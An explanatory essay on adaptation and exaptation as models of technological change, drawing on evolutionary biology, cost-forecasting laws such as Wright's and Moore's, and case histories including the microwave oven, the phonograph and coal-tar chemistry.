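# Exaptation and adaptation as models of technological change

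## What adaptation and exaptation mean

Adaptation and exaptation are two ways that something can become suited to a use. In adaptation, natural selection shapes an organism for that use, or engineers and buyers shape a machine for it. In exaptation, something that already exists, whether it arose for another use or for none, acquires a new use. Both terms come from evolutionary biology, and innovation researchers later borrowed them to describe how technology changes.

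The microwave oven is a useful example because it involves both adaptation and exaptation. Its microwaves come from a magnetron, a vacuum tube that armed forces used for short-range radar in the Second World War. Most of the demand for magnetrons ended with the war, and manufacturers such as the American company Raytheon looked for other uses for them, as Ackerman (2016) recounts in *A Brief History of the Microwave Oven*. Engineers already knew that radio waves heat certain materials. Westinghouse had cooked steaks and potatoes between two metal plates at the 1933 World's Fair in Chicago, using a 10-kilowatt shortwave transmitter, but no product followed.

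Percy Spencer, a Raytheon engineer, applied for a patent on microwave cooking on 8 October 1945. In the text on Google Patents, *Method of treating foodstuffs*, Spencer conceded that others had cooked with electromagnetic energy before him. They had used frequencies of 50 megahertz at most, he wrote, and at those frequencies the process took far too much energy to be practical. Waves of about 10 centimetres, which a magnetron could supply, made it cheap. By his figures a potato needed about 240 kilowatt-seconds, against 72,000 in an electric oven. (The second number works out at 20 kilowatt-hours, which is a great deal of electricity for one potato, so the comparison probably flatters the invention.)

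In popular accounts, Spencer discovered all this when a snack began to cook in his pocket, a peanut bar in the version Ackerman quotes and a chocolate bar in Lemelson-MIT's *Percy Spencer*. According to a 1984 history by the Raytheon researcher John Osepchuk, Spencer's subordinates remembered a slower discovery, in which many people noticed warmth near the tubes and some of them experimented on purpose. So the oven is a poor example of pure luck, though *Quantifying exaptation in scientific evolution* (Ferreira, Reisz and colleagues, 2020) cites it as a chance discovery. Exaptation doesn't require an accident, only that the thing existed before the use.

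The microwave oven began as an exaptation, when Raytheon used a radar tube to heat food. By 1946 the company had an oven for restaurants and for reheating meals on aeroplanes. It weighed about 750 pounds, stood six feet tall and cost $3,000, and its tube needed constant water cooling. Making it small and cheap enough for a home kitchen took two decades of adaptation. Tappan, working under licence, sold a wall-mounted home model for $1,295 in 1955, and a $495 countertop version arrived in 1967.

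### Function and effect

Gould and Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" in *Exaptation* (1982). They complained that biologists used "adaptation" in two senses without noticing. Sometimes it meant a feature that natural selection had built for the job it now does, and sometimes it meant any feature that is useful now, whatever its history. A feature can fit the second sense but not the first, as an example from Darwin shows. Young mammals have unfused seams between their skull bones, which help the head through the birth canal. But young birds and reptiles have the same seams, and they only have to break out of an egg. So although the seams are useful and perhaps indispensable when mammals are born, selection did not build them for that purpose.

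Gould and Vrba proposed keeping "adaptation" for features that selection built for their current role. An exaptation is a feature that evolved for some other use, or for none, and that organisms later co-opted for a new use. They also distinguished a feature's *function*, which is what selection or a designer shaped it to do, from its *effects*, which are anything else it does, however useful. In a radar set, the magnetron's function was to emit microwaves, and heating food was an effect. On this strict usage, cooking remains an effect of the tube even inside an oven, until somebody redesigns the tube for cooking. That sounds odd, but the purpose of the terms is to keep a feature's history visible.

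Some exaptations began as adaptations for an earlier job, as the magnetron did, while others began with no job at all. Gould and Vrba's leading candidate for the second group is repetitive DNA, stretches of genetic material that may accumulate because they can copy themselves without harming the organism, and that later mutate into something useful. *The Economic Implications of Exaptation* (Dew, Sarasvathy and Venkataraman, 2002), which applies the definitions to technology almost unchanged, gives an industrial equivalent in plastics, which manufacturers after the war made largely from unwanted by-products of oil refining.

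Gould and Vrba cared most about features that began with no function. They wrote that they would not have written the paper if every exaptation had started as an adaptation for something else. They believed that the stock of useless features was the main source of evolutionary flexibility, a large claim that they supported with examples but no count. Later usage has often excluded such features. For example, a standard textbook, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), *Sex and Death*, defines an exaptation as an adaptation for one purpose that now serves another.

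Gould and Lewontin (1979) had already introduced the best-known analogy for such by-products in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that appear whenever a builder sets a dome on rounded arches. The mosaics in St Mark's in Venice fill these spaces so well that a visitor could mistake the decoration for the reason the spaces exist.

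Exaptation also differs from *recombination*, which means making a new technology by joining existing ones. Dew and colleagues describe exaptation as bringing a technology together with a new domain of use, rather than with another technology. The two processes often occur together. Spencer's patent, for example, joined magnetrons to a waveguide and a conveyor belt, and also gave the magnetrons a new use.

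### Feathers and the trouble with "preadaptation"

Feathers are the usual biological example. In the scenario that Gould and Vrba set out, feathers first evolved to keep a small running animal warm. Larger feathers on the arms then helped it catch insects, and later made flight possible. Wings have since gained another use in the black heron of Africa, which spreads them to shade shallow water so that it can see fish. Its wings appear no different from those of related herons that don't hunt this way.

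Gould and Vrba did not vouch for this story, but they said that a small, running, feathered dinosaur ancestral to birds would support it. Palaeontologists have since found traces of feathered dinosaurs that could not fly, as Pievani and Sanguettoli (2020) note in *The Evolution of Exaptation, and How Exaptation Survived Dennett's Criticism*. Some of those dinosaurs were coloured, so before feathers were used for flight, they may have helped attract mates as well as keep the animals warm.

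Before 1982, biologists called this "preadaptation". They needed the term to answer Darwin's critic St George Mivart, who asked in 1871 how the early stages of a useful structure could have been any use. Their answer was that the early stages did something else, so an early wing, for example, was useful for something other than flight. But "preadaptation" suggests that feathers on a running dinosaur evolved in preparation for flight, and textbook writers regularly introduced the term and then apologised for it.

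Gould and Vrba thought that apologizing for the term "preadaptation" was not enough. If an adaptation is a feature that selection built for its current function, nothing can be adapted in advance to a function it does not yet have, so the term contradicts itself. It also excludes features that originally had no function. Gould and Vrba said that feathers were only *potential* exaptations for flight in dinosaurs that did not yet fly. The same care helps with machines. In 1943 a radar magnetron was a potential exaptation for cooking, and potentially for any number of other uses that never came about.

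### Co-option and refinement take turns

A feature rarely serves a new use very well at first. Gould and Vrba therefore expected selection to then refine it for its new role, and they called the results secondary adaptations. Bone may be an example. On one account they discuss, early vertebrates laid down calcium phosphate in the skin as a store of phosphate for their muscles, and bone began supporting the body only much later. The chemistry of making bone would then be an exaptation for support, while the heavier mineral deposits and the arrangement of bones into an internal skeleton would be secondary adaptations.

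Any long history of a complex feature will contain both adaptation and exaptation, often several times. It is therefore more useful to ask which steps determine how fast a technology advances, and which steps people could have predicted, than to ask whether technology advances by one process or the other.

Spencer applied for a patent on microwave cooking within two months of Japan's surrender, but households had no countertop model until 1967. Counting from 1945, refinement took nearly all the time. But Westinghouse had already cooked steaks with radio waves in 1933. If Spencer's diagnosis was right, progress over the next twelve years was held up by the lack of a practical source of much shorter waves. That source came out of military radar, and nobody in the business of cooking was developing it.

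The adaptation was easier to predict than the exaptation. Anyone who saw a 750-pound Radarange could have guessed that later models would be smaller and cheaper. A visitor to the World's Fair could have guessed that people would one day cook with radio waves, but very few would have guessed that the technology would come from work on detecting aircraft. One example can't show that technology usually develops this way, but it does show why adaptation and exaptation need separate forecasts.

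### Dennett's objection

The philosopher Daniel Dennett saw very little in the distinction. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett (1995) argued that no function lasts for ever and that every adaptation, if traced back far enough, developed from a structure that had a different use or no use. Every adaptation would then be an exaptation, and the two terms would not mark a real difference. Dennett agreed that "preadaptation" was a terrible term and was happy to accept "exaptation" as a tidier way of stating what Darwinians already believed. But he rejected Gould's further suggestion that exaptation offered a non-Darwinian alternative, because it excluded only evolution with foresight, which orthodox biologists already excluded.

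*Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), a post on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True, repeats the complaint, using penguins as an example. Penguins' ancestors used their wings to fly, and selection modified those wings for swimming. The post argues that such a change of function doesn't justify a new word.

Dennett seems to be right against Gould's more ambitious claims. Pievani and Sanguettoli, who defend exaptation, present it as a complement to adaptation and place it firmly inside Darwinian theory. But the distinction is still useful despite the regress. Every adult was once a child, yet it is informative to say that someone is a child today. Calling a trait an exaptation is informative in the same way, once we specify a function and a time. Feathers were exaptations for flight when birds first took off, even though they had themselves developed from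 something older.

Specifying the job and the date matters because adaptation and exaptation support different predictions. If a feature has been under *selection pressure* for a job, meaning that something such as survival in nature or the choices of buyers and engineers has favoured the variants that do the job better, then its past improvement at that job is some guide to its future improvement. A feature that is about to be co-opted has no such record at its new job. Gould and Vrba say that exaptations originate randomly with respect to their effects. Studying the pressure for the new job therefore doesn't help predict an exaptation, because that pressure did not produce the feature. Predicting one requires looking through what already exists. Dew and colleagues add that the order of events also matters a great deal economically, because developing a technology is expensive and somebody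 may already have paid for it.

Researchers can sometimes examine potential exaptations before any organism uses them. Pievani and Sanguettoli describe a 2013 study in which Aditya Barve and Andreas Wagner used computer models to sample random networks of metabolic reactions, requiring only that each network could sustain life on one particular carbon source. The networks could typically sustain life on other carbon sources too, and these extra abilities are potential exaptations. The study depended on having a list of the relevant chemical reactions. No comparable list exists of the uses of a vacuum tube, and Dew and colleagues doubt that anyone could ever write one.

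### The level of description

The function is harder to specify than the date, because correct descriptions of the same technology can lead to different classifications. If the magnetron is described as a device for producing waves of about ten centimetres, its function never changed, since it did that in both radar and Spencer's patent. Its function changed completely if it is described as part of a system for finding aircraft. The oven as a whole was an adaptation from the beginning, because Raytheon designed it to cook.

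Compact discs raise the same difficulty. Dew and colleagues count them as an exaptation because James Russell invented the system to play music without wear, and researchers at his laboratory then used it to store experimental data. But the disc held digital information in both cases, so data storage was a new function only if the original function is defined as storing music rather than storing digital information. Any estimate of how common exaptation is depends on such definitions. Ferreira and colleagues, for instance, treat a physics paper as co-opted when papers in other subfields cite it, a much looser standard than the one applied to Spencer.

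For forecasting, the sensible level is the one at which people measure the quantity of interest. Someone tracking the power output of magnetrons would have noticed nothing special about October 1945, because the tube had not changed. But the energy needed to cook a potato by radio waves fell sharply then, if Spencer was right about the older methods.

### Why a forecaster would care

A fall of that kind may be a *discontinuity*, which is a jump in a measured quantity far beyond what its earlier trend predicted. People usually measure its size in years of progress at the old rate. If a machine's top speed has been rising by 10 kilometres an hour each year and a new model adds 100, the jump equals ten years of progress.

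An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Better systems would do better research, which would produce even better systems. It need not begin with a sudden jump, because a feedback loop can also speed up gradually.

If technology advances mainly by adaptation, past improvement at AI research and the effort going into it should be a reasonable guide for forecasting such an event, and a large jump would be a surprise. If exaptation matters more, that record may be misleading, because an ability that developers built for some other purpose might turn out to serve AI research well without having appeared in the earlier trend. That would make the timing harder to predict. The result would not necessarily come fast, since a newly co-opted system might still need years of refinement, as the Radarange did.

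## The view that technology advances by adaptation

On this view, most technological progress comes from people making existing things slightly better at the jobs they already do. Inventions matter, but a new invention is usually crude, as the first microwave oven was, and most of its eventual value comes from later refinement. Economists have supported the view with a theory of how firms and engineers behave, and researchers have collected cost records in which improvement is steady enough to forecast.

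### Firms, routines and trajectories

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave the theory its best-known form in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They argued that real firms follow routines, which are settled ways of making things, hiring people and deciding what to research. They objected to the textbook model of the firm, in which managers know every available technique and choose the most profitable one.

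A firm's routines play roughly the role that genes play in biology. Retention occurs because staff keep using them. Variation occurs when profits fall too low and managers look for better routines, either by altering what the firm already does or by copying a competitor. Selection happens in the market, where firms with better routines earn more and expand, so their routines account for a growing share of the industry's output.

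Search in these models is mostly local. A firm is much more likely to find a technique close to its present one than a distant one, so its technology changes in small steps. Nelson and Winter simulated an economy of such firms, and it grew roughly as the American economy had in the first half of the twentieth century. The simulation shows that steady growth is possible even if nobody works out the best technique. It doesn't prove that real firms behave like the simulated ones, because conventional growth models can also fit the American figures.

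Technology can also advance by small steps in one direction for a long time. Nelson and Winter's example was the Douglas DC-3, a 1930s airliner with a metal skin, low wings and piston engines. For about two decades afterwards, most aircraft designers kept the same layout and worked on better engines and larger, more efficient aeroplanes.

Giovanni Dosi, another economist, developed this idea in *Technological Paradigms and Technological Trajectories* (1982). He adapted the term "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn's account of science. A technological paradigm is a shared understanding among engineers of which problems matter and which principles and materials to use in solving them. A trajectory is the path that ordinary problem-solving takes within a paradigm. Engineers advance along it by improving a technology on a few agreed measures or by easing the trade-offs between them, as when they make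 an aero engine more powerful without making it heavier. Dosi added that a paradigm can blind engineers to possibilities outside it.

If buyers and engineers care about the same few measures for decades, selection pressure stays roughly constant, and those measures should improve fairly smoothly. Cost is the easiest measure to check.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, published the oldest rule of this kind in 1936, using the costs of building aeroplanes. Each time the total number built doubles, the cost of the next one falls by the same percentage. As a formula:

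cost = C0 × x^(-b)

Here x is cumulative production, the number of units made so far, C0 is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly cost falls as x grows. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(-b). If cost falls by 20% per doubling, then 2^(-b) = 0.8, which gives b of about 0.32. If the first unit costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the fourth $640, and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, about $107. The first doubling takes one extra unit and the tenth takes 512, so if a firm makes the same number of units every year, its costs fall more and more slowly.

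The 20% figure is a popular rule of thumb that goes back to Wright's paper, according to the magazine Phenomenal World (2023). The Boston Consulting Group promoted these "experience curves" to businesses from the 1960s. Economists have long complained that the curves mix up learning with other causes of falling costs.

Moore's law links progress to the calendar instead. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Researchers now use the name for a more general claim, that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

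cost = C0 × e^(-mt)

In this version, C0 is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and m is the rate of decline.

The two laws have different practical implications. If production causes progress, a government can make solar panels cheaper sooner by buying more of them, but if costs simply fall with time, it might as well wait. The laws often give the same forecast, however, for a reason that Devendra Sahal pointed out. If cumulative production grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(gt), Wright's formula makes cost proportional to e^(-bgt), which is Moore's law with m equal to b times g. Nobody could then tell from the cost figures alone which law was at work. For example, if b is 0.32 and cumulative production doubles every two years, cost falls by 20% every two years, or about 10.6% a year.

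### Testing the laws on past data

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer memory and beer. Each record covered between 10 and 39 years. The researchers used hindcasting, in which they fitted each formula to the data available at some past date and forecast costs in the years that followed. They scored each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs, so a forecast three times too high is as bad as one three times too low, however much the product costs.

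Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. William Nordhaus's formula, which combined the two, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so Sahal's argument applied and the two laws were hard to tell apart using the data. Information technology improved faster than most other technologies, but its costs followed the same kind of curve.

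The errors grew with the forecasting horizon. The square root of the logarithmic error rose in a straight line, at a typical rate of 2.5% a year. For example, using data up to 2009, the researchers forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The forecasts could therefore be wrong by a factor of about two after a decade and about five after two decades, which is imprecise, but solar costs had been changing by much larger factors.

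The choice of law made little difference to accuracy. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) similarly reports that Wright's law was only slightly better than Moore's, and that the two usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much confidence such forecasts deserve. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so it changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock that later years don't undo. From 66 technologies they kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five most recent yearly changes. To compare technologies as different as milk and transistors,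 they divided each forecast error by the technology's usual variation from year to year.

The model implies that the average squared error should grow roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is now the number of past yearly changes that the forecaster has used. Random shocks accumulate over the years, which accounts for the τ. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the average rate of progress, and it gets smaller as the forecaster uses a longer record. With five past changes, the expression equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for a forecast twenty years ahead, so the typical error becomes about nine times as large. With sixteen past changes, the twenty-year figure drops from 100 to 45.

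The actual errors grew in this way. Their overall size matched the model only when Farmer and Lafond allowed for good and bad years coming in runs. Without that allowance, the predicted squared errors were about half the actual ones.

This is impressive support for forecasting by extrapolation, because the method uses no information about how a product works or who is trying to improve it. Some of the records contain obvious breaks in trend, and the error figures include the effects of those breaks. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks are not large and common enough to prevent useful forecasting, although surveys of sudden jumps are a better guide to how often the largest breaks happen.

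Their selection of technologies probably makes the method look better than it is. They used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. The 13 technologies they left out include crude oil and nuclear electricity. Solar cells and nuclear power stations both came into practical use in the late 1950s, so somebody choosing between them in 1960 had no trend to extend for either. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell from $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013, while nuclear electricity generally became two or three times more expensive.

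It is also unclear whether these methods tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. In Farmer and Lafond's data, progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about a decade, though few technologies had records long enough to test this. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a 2021 comparison of six energy technologies in which experts and statistical models both tended to predict smaller cost reductions than actually occurred.

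### When the rate of improvement changes

The value of b may not stay constant as a technology matures. In *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues compared learning rates, meaning the percentage fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production, across phases of growth. The learning rate rose between a technology's formative phase and its phase of accelerating growth in 35 of 49 cases. Fitting Wright's law to a technology's earliest years may therefore underestimate b. But when growth later stabilised, the *annual* rate of cost reduction rose in only 6 of 19 cases. Costs can fall faster per doubling and still fall more slowly per year, because a mature industry takes longer to double its cumulative production.

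A technology's improvement can also slow because one part of it stops improving. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, used data from more than 60 countries to separate the costs of solar and wind power into components. Since 1990, the cost of solar panels and the other costs of building a solar farm, such as installation and permits, have both fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. This is probably because manufacturers made wind power cheaper partly by building bigger turbines, which are harder to install.

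If these trends continue, installation costs will make up a growing share of the cost of wind power, which will level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast $43 for wind in 2050 and $8 for solar. A single trend line through the past total cost of wind power would miss the slowdown. *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology* (2025) similarly warns that simple learning curves can underestimate cost reductions while manufacturers are making a technology bigger, and overestimate them once it approaches its maximum size.

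The new data provide a more limited test than those forecasts might suggest. Baumgärtner and Farmer fitted their model to five years of data at a time and predicted how far each country's installation and other non-equipment costs would be from the world average. For forecasts two years ahead, the correlation with the actual figures was about 0.78 for solar and 0.63 for wind. They justified the method for worldwide trends mostly with the earlier studies, since two short records provided little evidence about it.

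Solar power may eventually provide a way to test Wright's law against Moore's. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. The slowdown would not affect costs under Moore's law, but under Wright's law costs would fall more slowly, and solar electricity would cost $12 to $15 per megawatt-hour in 2050 rather than the $8 expected under Moore's. Baumgärtner and Farmer also mention a study of production in the Second World War, in which extra demand lowered prices, as Wright's law implies, although an exponential trend forecast about equally well. Effort therefore probably causes at least part of the progress, and time has probably predicted progress well only because effort has grown so steadily.

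### Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves

Most of these records cover a few decades of one technology, and no technology improves forever. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts this but argues that overall progress continues. Fisher and Severini (2025) explain in *Making AI Inevitable* that Kurzweil thinks each technology follows an S-curve, with slow progress at first, then rapid growth and finally a plateau. Before or around the time it levels off, another technology takes over. This "cascade of S-curves" adds up to one smooth exponential. Kurzweil's main example is the amount of computation that a dollar buys, which kept rising as engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

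Successive S-curves do not automatically add up to exponential growth. If each new technology takes ten years to mature and multiplies performance by ten, performance goes from 1 to 10, 100 and 1,000, which is roughly exponential. But if each one *adds* ten units instead, performance goes from 1 to 11, 21 and 31, and growth is only linear. Kurzweil's argument therefore requires each successor to have a proportionally higher ceiling than the last and to arrive on time, and the shape of an S-curve guarantees neither.

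Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used, objects that the whole exponential may be the middle of a larger S-curve. An S-curve far below its ceiling looks almost exactly like an exponential, so the two are hard to tell apart in advance. Kurzweil replies that he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling-off will take. This is a large concession, because forecasters want to know the timing. But ceilings are hard to predict too. Fisher and Severini note that Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to stop at about 72%, whereas about 92% of Americans are now online.

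The history of computing supports Kurzweil's claim of continuity, but a constant exponential doesn't describe it well. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. Kurzweil extends the pattern much further, from the Big Bang to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. Cost records for a few dozen products can't support that extrapolation, and they don't settle how far forecasters can extend trends in AI capability.

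### What a trend line leaves out

The main objection to this view is that a trend line follows one measure of one function, so it can't reveal a function that nobody is measuring yet. The way the cost studies had to choose their data makes this problem worse. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if it "retained a functional unit" throughout the period, because otherwise they could not have compared its cost from one year to the next. This rule excluded any product that turned into something else.

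Farmer and Lafond's data include the price of electric ranges, which fell by about 2% a year. A forecaster could have extended that trend accurately without learning anything about microwave ovens, which don't count as ranges. Similarly, *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) mentions that the cost of the Model T Ford followed Wright's law quite well for a time. Ford nevertheless stopped making the car in 1927, after many buyers had come to prefer more comfortable ones. The cost curve described how efficiently Ford could make the Model T but didn't measure whether people still wanted it.

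Defenders of trend forecasting can reply that broader measures have survived many changes in the underlying technology. The trend in the price of computation continued when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, though someone following only the price of tubes would have missed the transistor. Similarly, solar cells were first put to practical use powering the Vanguard I satellite in 1958 and now supply electricity grids, but the cost of a watt of capacity is a sensible measure for both uses. The sensible response to the objection is therefore to track the most general measure available, such as the cost of computation or electricity, rather than tie a forecast to one device.

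This is a good reply when people already know what they want more of. Engineers wanted cheaper computation before they had transistors, and any new device that supplied it would show up on the same graph. The reply is much less helpful for a use nobody has thought of, since nobody will have collected data on it. The long graphs also involve some hindsight, because historians draw them for functions where better technologies kept appearing, and choose which machines to include after seeing which succeeded. The price of coal, by contrast, has shown no long-term trend over 150 years.

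Even a reliable aggregate trend doesn't show that adaptation produced it. Engineers had used relays in telegraph and telephone systems, and vacuum tubes in radios, before anyone built computers out of them. On a graph of the cost of computation, those borrowed parts look like improvements to parts designed for computing. A forecaster can therefore trust the trend and still be wrong about where the next improvement will come from.

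## The view that technology advances by exaptation

On this view, the most important step is giving an existing thing a new use. Trend lines usually miss this step because they start only once an industry has a product to refine and a price to record. Supporters accept that making the thing better at its new use takes most of the time and money, but they think this refinement explains little about why the industry exists.

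Dew and colleagues gave the argument its standard form in economics. They complained that researchers had focused so closely on how products come to suit their users that they had neglected where the products came from.

### The argument from unselected effects

The argument starts from the premise that a machine is a bundle of parts and buyers choose the whole bundle. Dew and colleagues borrow an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, who held that complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that each part behaves more or less independently of the others in the short run. A part can therefore work badly, or do something nobody wanted, and still spread because the machine as a whole is good. So every product in use has effects that nobody chose it for.

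A feature that people later exapt can have one of three origins. It may have been useful for an earlier job, as the compact disc was for playing music. It may have been a side effect that made no difference to the original use. For example, engineers developed vitrification to make radioactive waste safe by turning it into glass. The process is also hot enough to kill most biological agents, which was irrelevant to nuclear waste but makes it promising for hospital waste. Or the feature may have been a drawback that designers couldn't avoid, like the refinery by-products that manufacturers turned into plastics.

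A feature's usefulness also depends on its surroundings, so it can change while the product stays the same. In the 1960s Americans bought Japanese cars because they were cheap. The cars had small engines and used little fuel, but few buyers cared about that until the price of oil quadrupled after 1973. Honda then advertised its 1976 Accord as 40% more fuel-efficient than comparable American models. Dew and colleagues call this an exaptation by consumers, which stretches the term, since people still used the cars for driving.

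Dew and colleagues argue that nobody can write a finite list of what a technology might do, because its surroundings can change in endless ways. Even a complete inventory of existing devices would not provide a list of future products. They connect this to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated situations where people can calculate or learn the odds from true uncertainty, where no odds apply. A shipowner can insure against storms because insurers have records of them, but nobody can insure against true uncertainty because nobody knows what to write in the contract. Knight thought profit was the reward for bearing true uncertainty.

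Economists usually explained such uncertainty by pointing to scientific discoveries, which arrive from outside the economy. Dew and colleagues say that exaptation also produces it from inside, because people could go on finding new uses for what they already had even if science stopped.

They argue that entrepreneurs therefore can't create a new market by adapting to it. Market research describes the customers of products that already exist. A new market appears when somebody takes a technology developed for one field and tries it in another, and buyers there begin to shape it only after that.

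Cost gives firms a reason to proceed in this order. A firm can rarely justify years of research for customers who may never exist, but it can afford to try out a device that somebody else has paid for. According to the management scholar Daniel Levinthal, Westinghouse needed only a few weeks and a few thousand dollars to turn existing wireless equipment into a radio set for the public. This is the most persuasive part of the argument because the difference in cost is a reason to expect exaptation often, whereas the earlier steps establish only that it is always possible.

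An unintended consequence becomes an exaptation only when somebody uses it. The warmth near a radar tube, for example, became an exaptation when Raytheon sold an oven that cooked with it.

Dew and colleagues define exaptation by its new field of use, but their examples distinguish it less clearly from recombination. Early tractors had engines so heavy that they buckled the frame. Somebody eventually proposed using the rigid engine, gearbox and axle as the frame, which removed the need for a separate one. Dew and colleagues count this as an exaptation that came out of a combination. They also suggest that combining technologies disturbs an economy only when it leads to an exaptation. If any combination with a surprising benefit counts as an exaptation, the suggestion is nearly true by definition.

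### Edison's phonograph

Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877 with office dictation in mind. The next year he published a list, which Dew and colleagues take from the historian George Basalla, of ten uses for it in order of priority. Dictation came first, followed by talking books for the blind, lessons in public speaking, and music. The other six were preserving family sayings and the last words of the dying, making new sounds for music boxes and toys, building clocks that announced the time, recording the correct pronunciation of foreign languages, teaching spelling, and recording telephone calls.

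Edison spent about ten years trying to sell the phonograph to offices. In the early 1880s he declared that it had no commercial value. Meanwhile, other entrepreneurs fitted phonographs into boxes that played a popular tune for a coin, and these early jukeboxes did well at funfairs and seaside resorts. Edison still objected to them in 1891 because he thought they made a serious invention look trivial. He did not accept until the mid-1890s that the phonograph's main use would be entertainment.

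The first jukeboxes needed few technical changes and were refined for their new use later. This fits the expected sequence of adaptation for one use, exaptation to another, and further adaptation to the new one. Jukeboxes also created a demand for new recordings that helped start the music industry.

The case is weaker evidence that nobody could have listed the uses in advance. Dew and colleagues stress that the jukebox was not among Edison's ten, but music was fourth, and talking books and machines for recording telephone calls also became ordinary products in time. The list was rather good, but Edison was wrong about which use would make money first, and he didn't foresee that people would pay by the tune in public places. Some of the delay came from his distaste for the jukebox rather than from a failure of imagination.

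Sony had similar trouble with the tape recorder. German engineers had developed the technology during the war, and Sony first sold its machines to courts for recording proceedings and to schools for language teaching. The company printed a pamphlet of 999 possible uses, but such a long list was little help in choosing one. Sales took off in the 1960s, when people began to buy tapes of recorded music. Records had already been selling for decades, though, so anyone who compared tape with the phonograph had good reason to rank music near the top.

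The compact disc was easier still, because the first researchers to use it for data already knew they needed to store large amounts when they found the technology.

### Coal tar

Coal tar provides a longer case history for the view. In the early nineteenth century, towns began lighting their streets and buildings with gas made from coal, and the process left behind a noxious tar. In *Exploring the dynamics of novelty production through exaptation*, Andriani and Kaminska (2020) traced what was developed from the tar up to the 1950s and identified eight radical innovations. They judged that about half came mainly from somebody noticing an unexpected effect, while a known need or a scientific theory played a larger part in the others.

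Synthetic dye is the clearest case offered for this view. In 1856 an 18-year-old student named Perkin was trying to make quinine, the only effective treatment for malaria, from aniline, a component of coal tar. He got a strong purple substance instead. Chemists often came across new colours and threw them away as irrelevant. Perkin was an amateur painter and photographer, which may be why he paid attention. A test on silk, probably accidental, showed that the purple resisted light and washing, so he left his studies and opened a dye works with his family's money. Within two decades hundreds of companies had made more than 2,000 synthetic dyes, and the modern chemical industry grew out of their work.

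Psychiatric drugs developed less directly. In 1876 chemists used aniline to make hydrazine, which Germany later used to fuel a rocket-powered fighter plane. Drug companies experimented with the large stocks left over after the Second World War and found that hydrazine acted against tuberculosis. In 1952 doctors were testing a derivative, iproniazid, on tuberculosis patients when some became euphoric. Iproniazid became the first antidepressant and changed how psychiatrists thought about depression by suggesting that it had a chemical cause.

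The first antipsychotic, chlorpromazine, is a phenothiazine, one of a family of molecules whose core textile chemists had produced by modifying the dye methylene blue. The French company Rhône-Poulenc tested phenothiazines against malaria and found an allergy drug. Henri Laborit, a military surgeon, gave this drug to patients and noticed that they stayed calm even after major operations. He asked the company for a related compound that would act on the nervous system and prevent surgical shock. The company supplied chlorpromazine, which its chemist Paul Charpentier had first made in December 1950. In 1952 Laborit persuaded psychiatrists to try it, and the first patient, who had been extremely agitated, left hospital after three weeks.

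Andriani and Kaminska write that the company's internal notes do not mention psychiatric uses, and they treat this as proof that the discovery was unintended. In a footnote, however, they say that notes from 1951 and 1952 did mention such uses, though the company failed to see their importance. The move to psychiatry therefore involved more foresight than the main text implies. Chlorpromazine can still count as an exaptation, because Laborit wanted it for surgery and only afterwards recommended it to psychiatrists.

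Their account of antiseptic surgery is more contestable. Historians generally held that the surgeon Joseph Lister read Louis Pasteur's work on germs in 1865 and then looked for a substance to kill them. Andriani and Kaminska examined Lister's ward books in Glasgow and found that he had already used carbolic acid, another component of coal tar, on 8 December 1864. Infected wounds smelled much like sewage, and Lister had read that the town of Carlisle treated its sewage with carbolic acid, which stopped the smell and killed parasites that infected cattle.

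The ward books are good evidence that Lister didn't get the idea of using carbolic acid from Pasteur. But Andriani and Kaminska also conclude that practice came before theory, and their own evidence counts against this. Lister had studied infected wounds for years and already suspected that decomposition caused the trouble. He wrote that he had worked out the same principle as Pasteur before he knew of Pasteur's experiments. So he had a need and a theory when he heard about Carlisle, and he used carbolic acid in wounds for a purpose close to the one it served in sewers.

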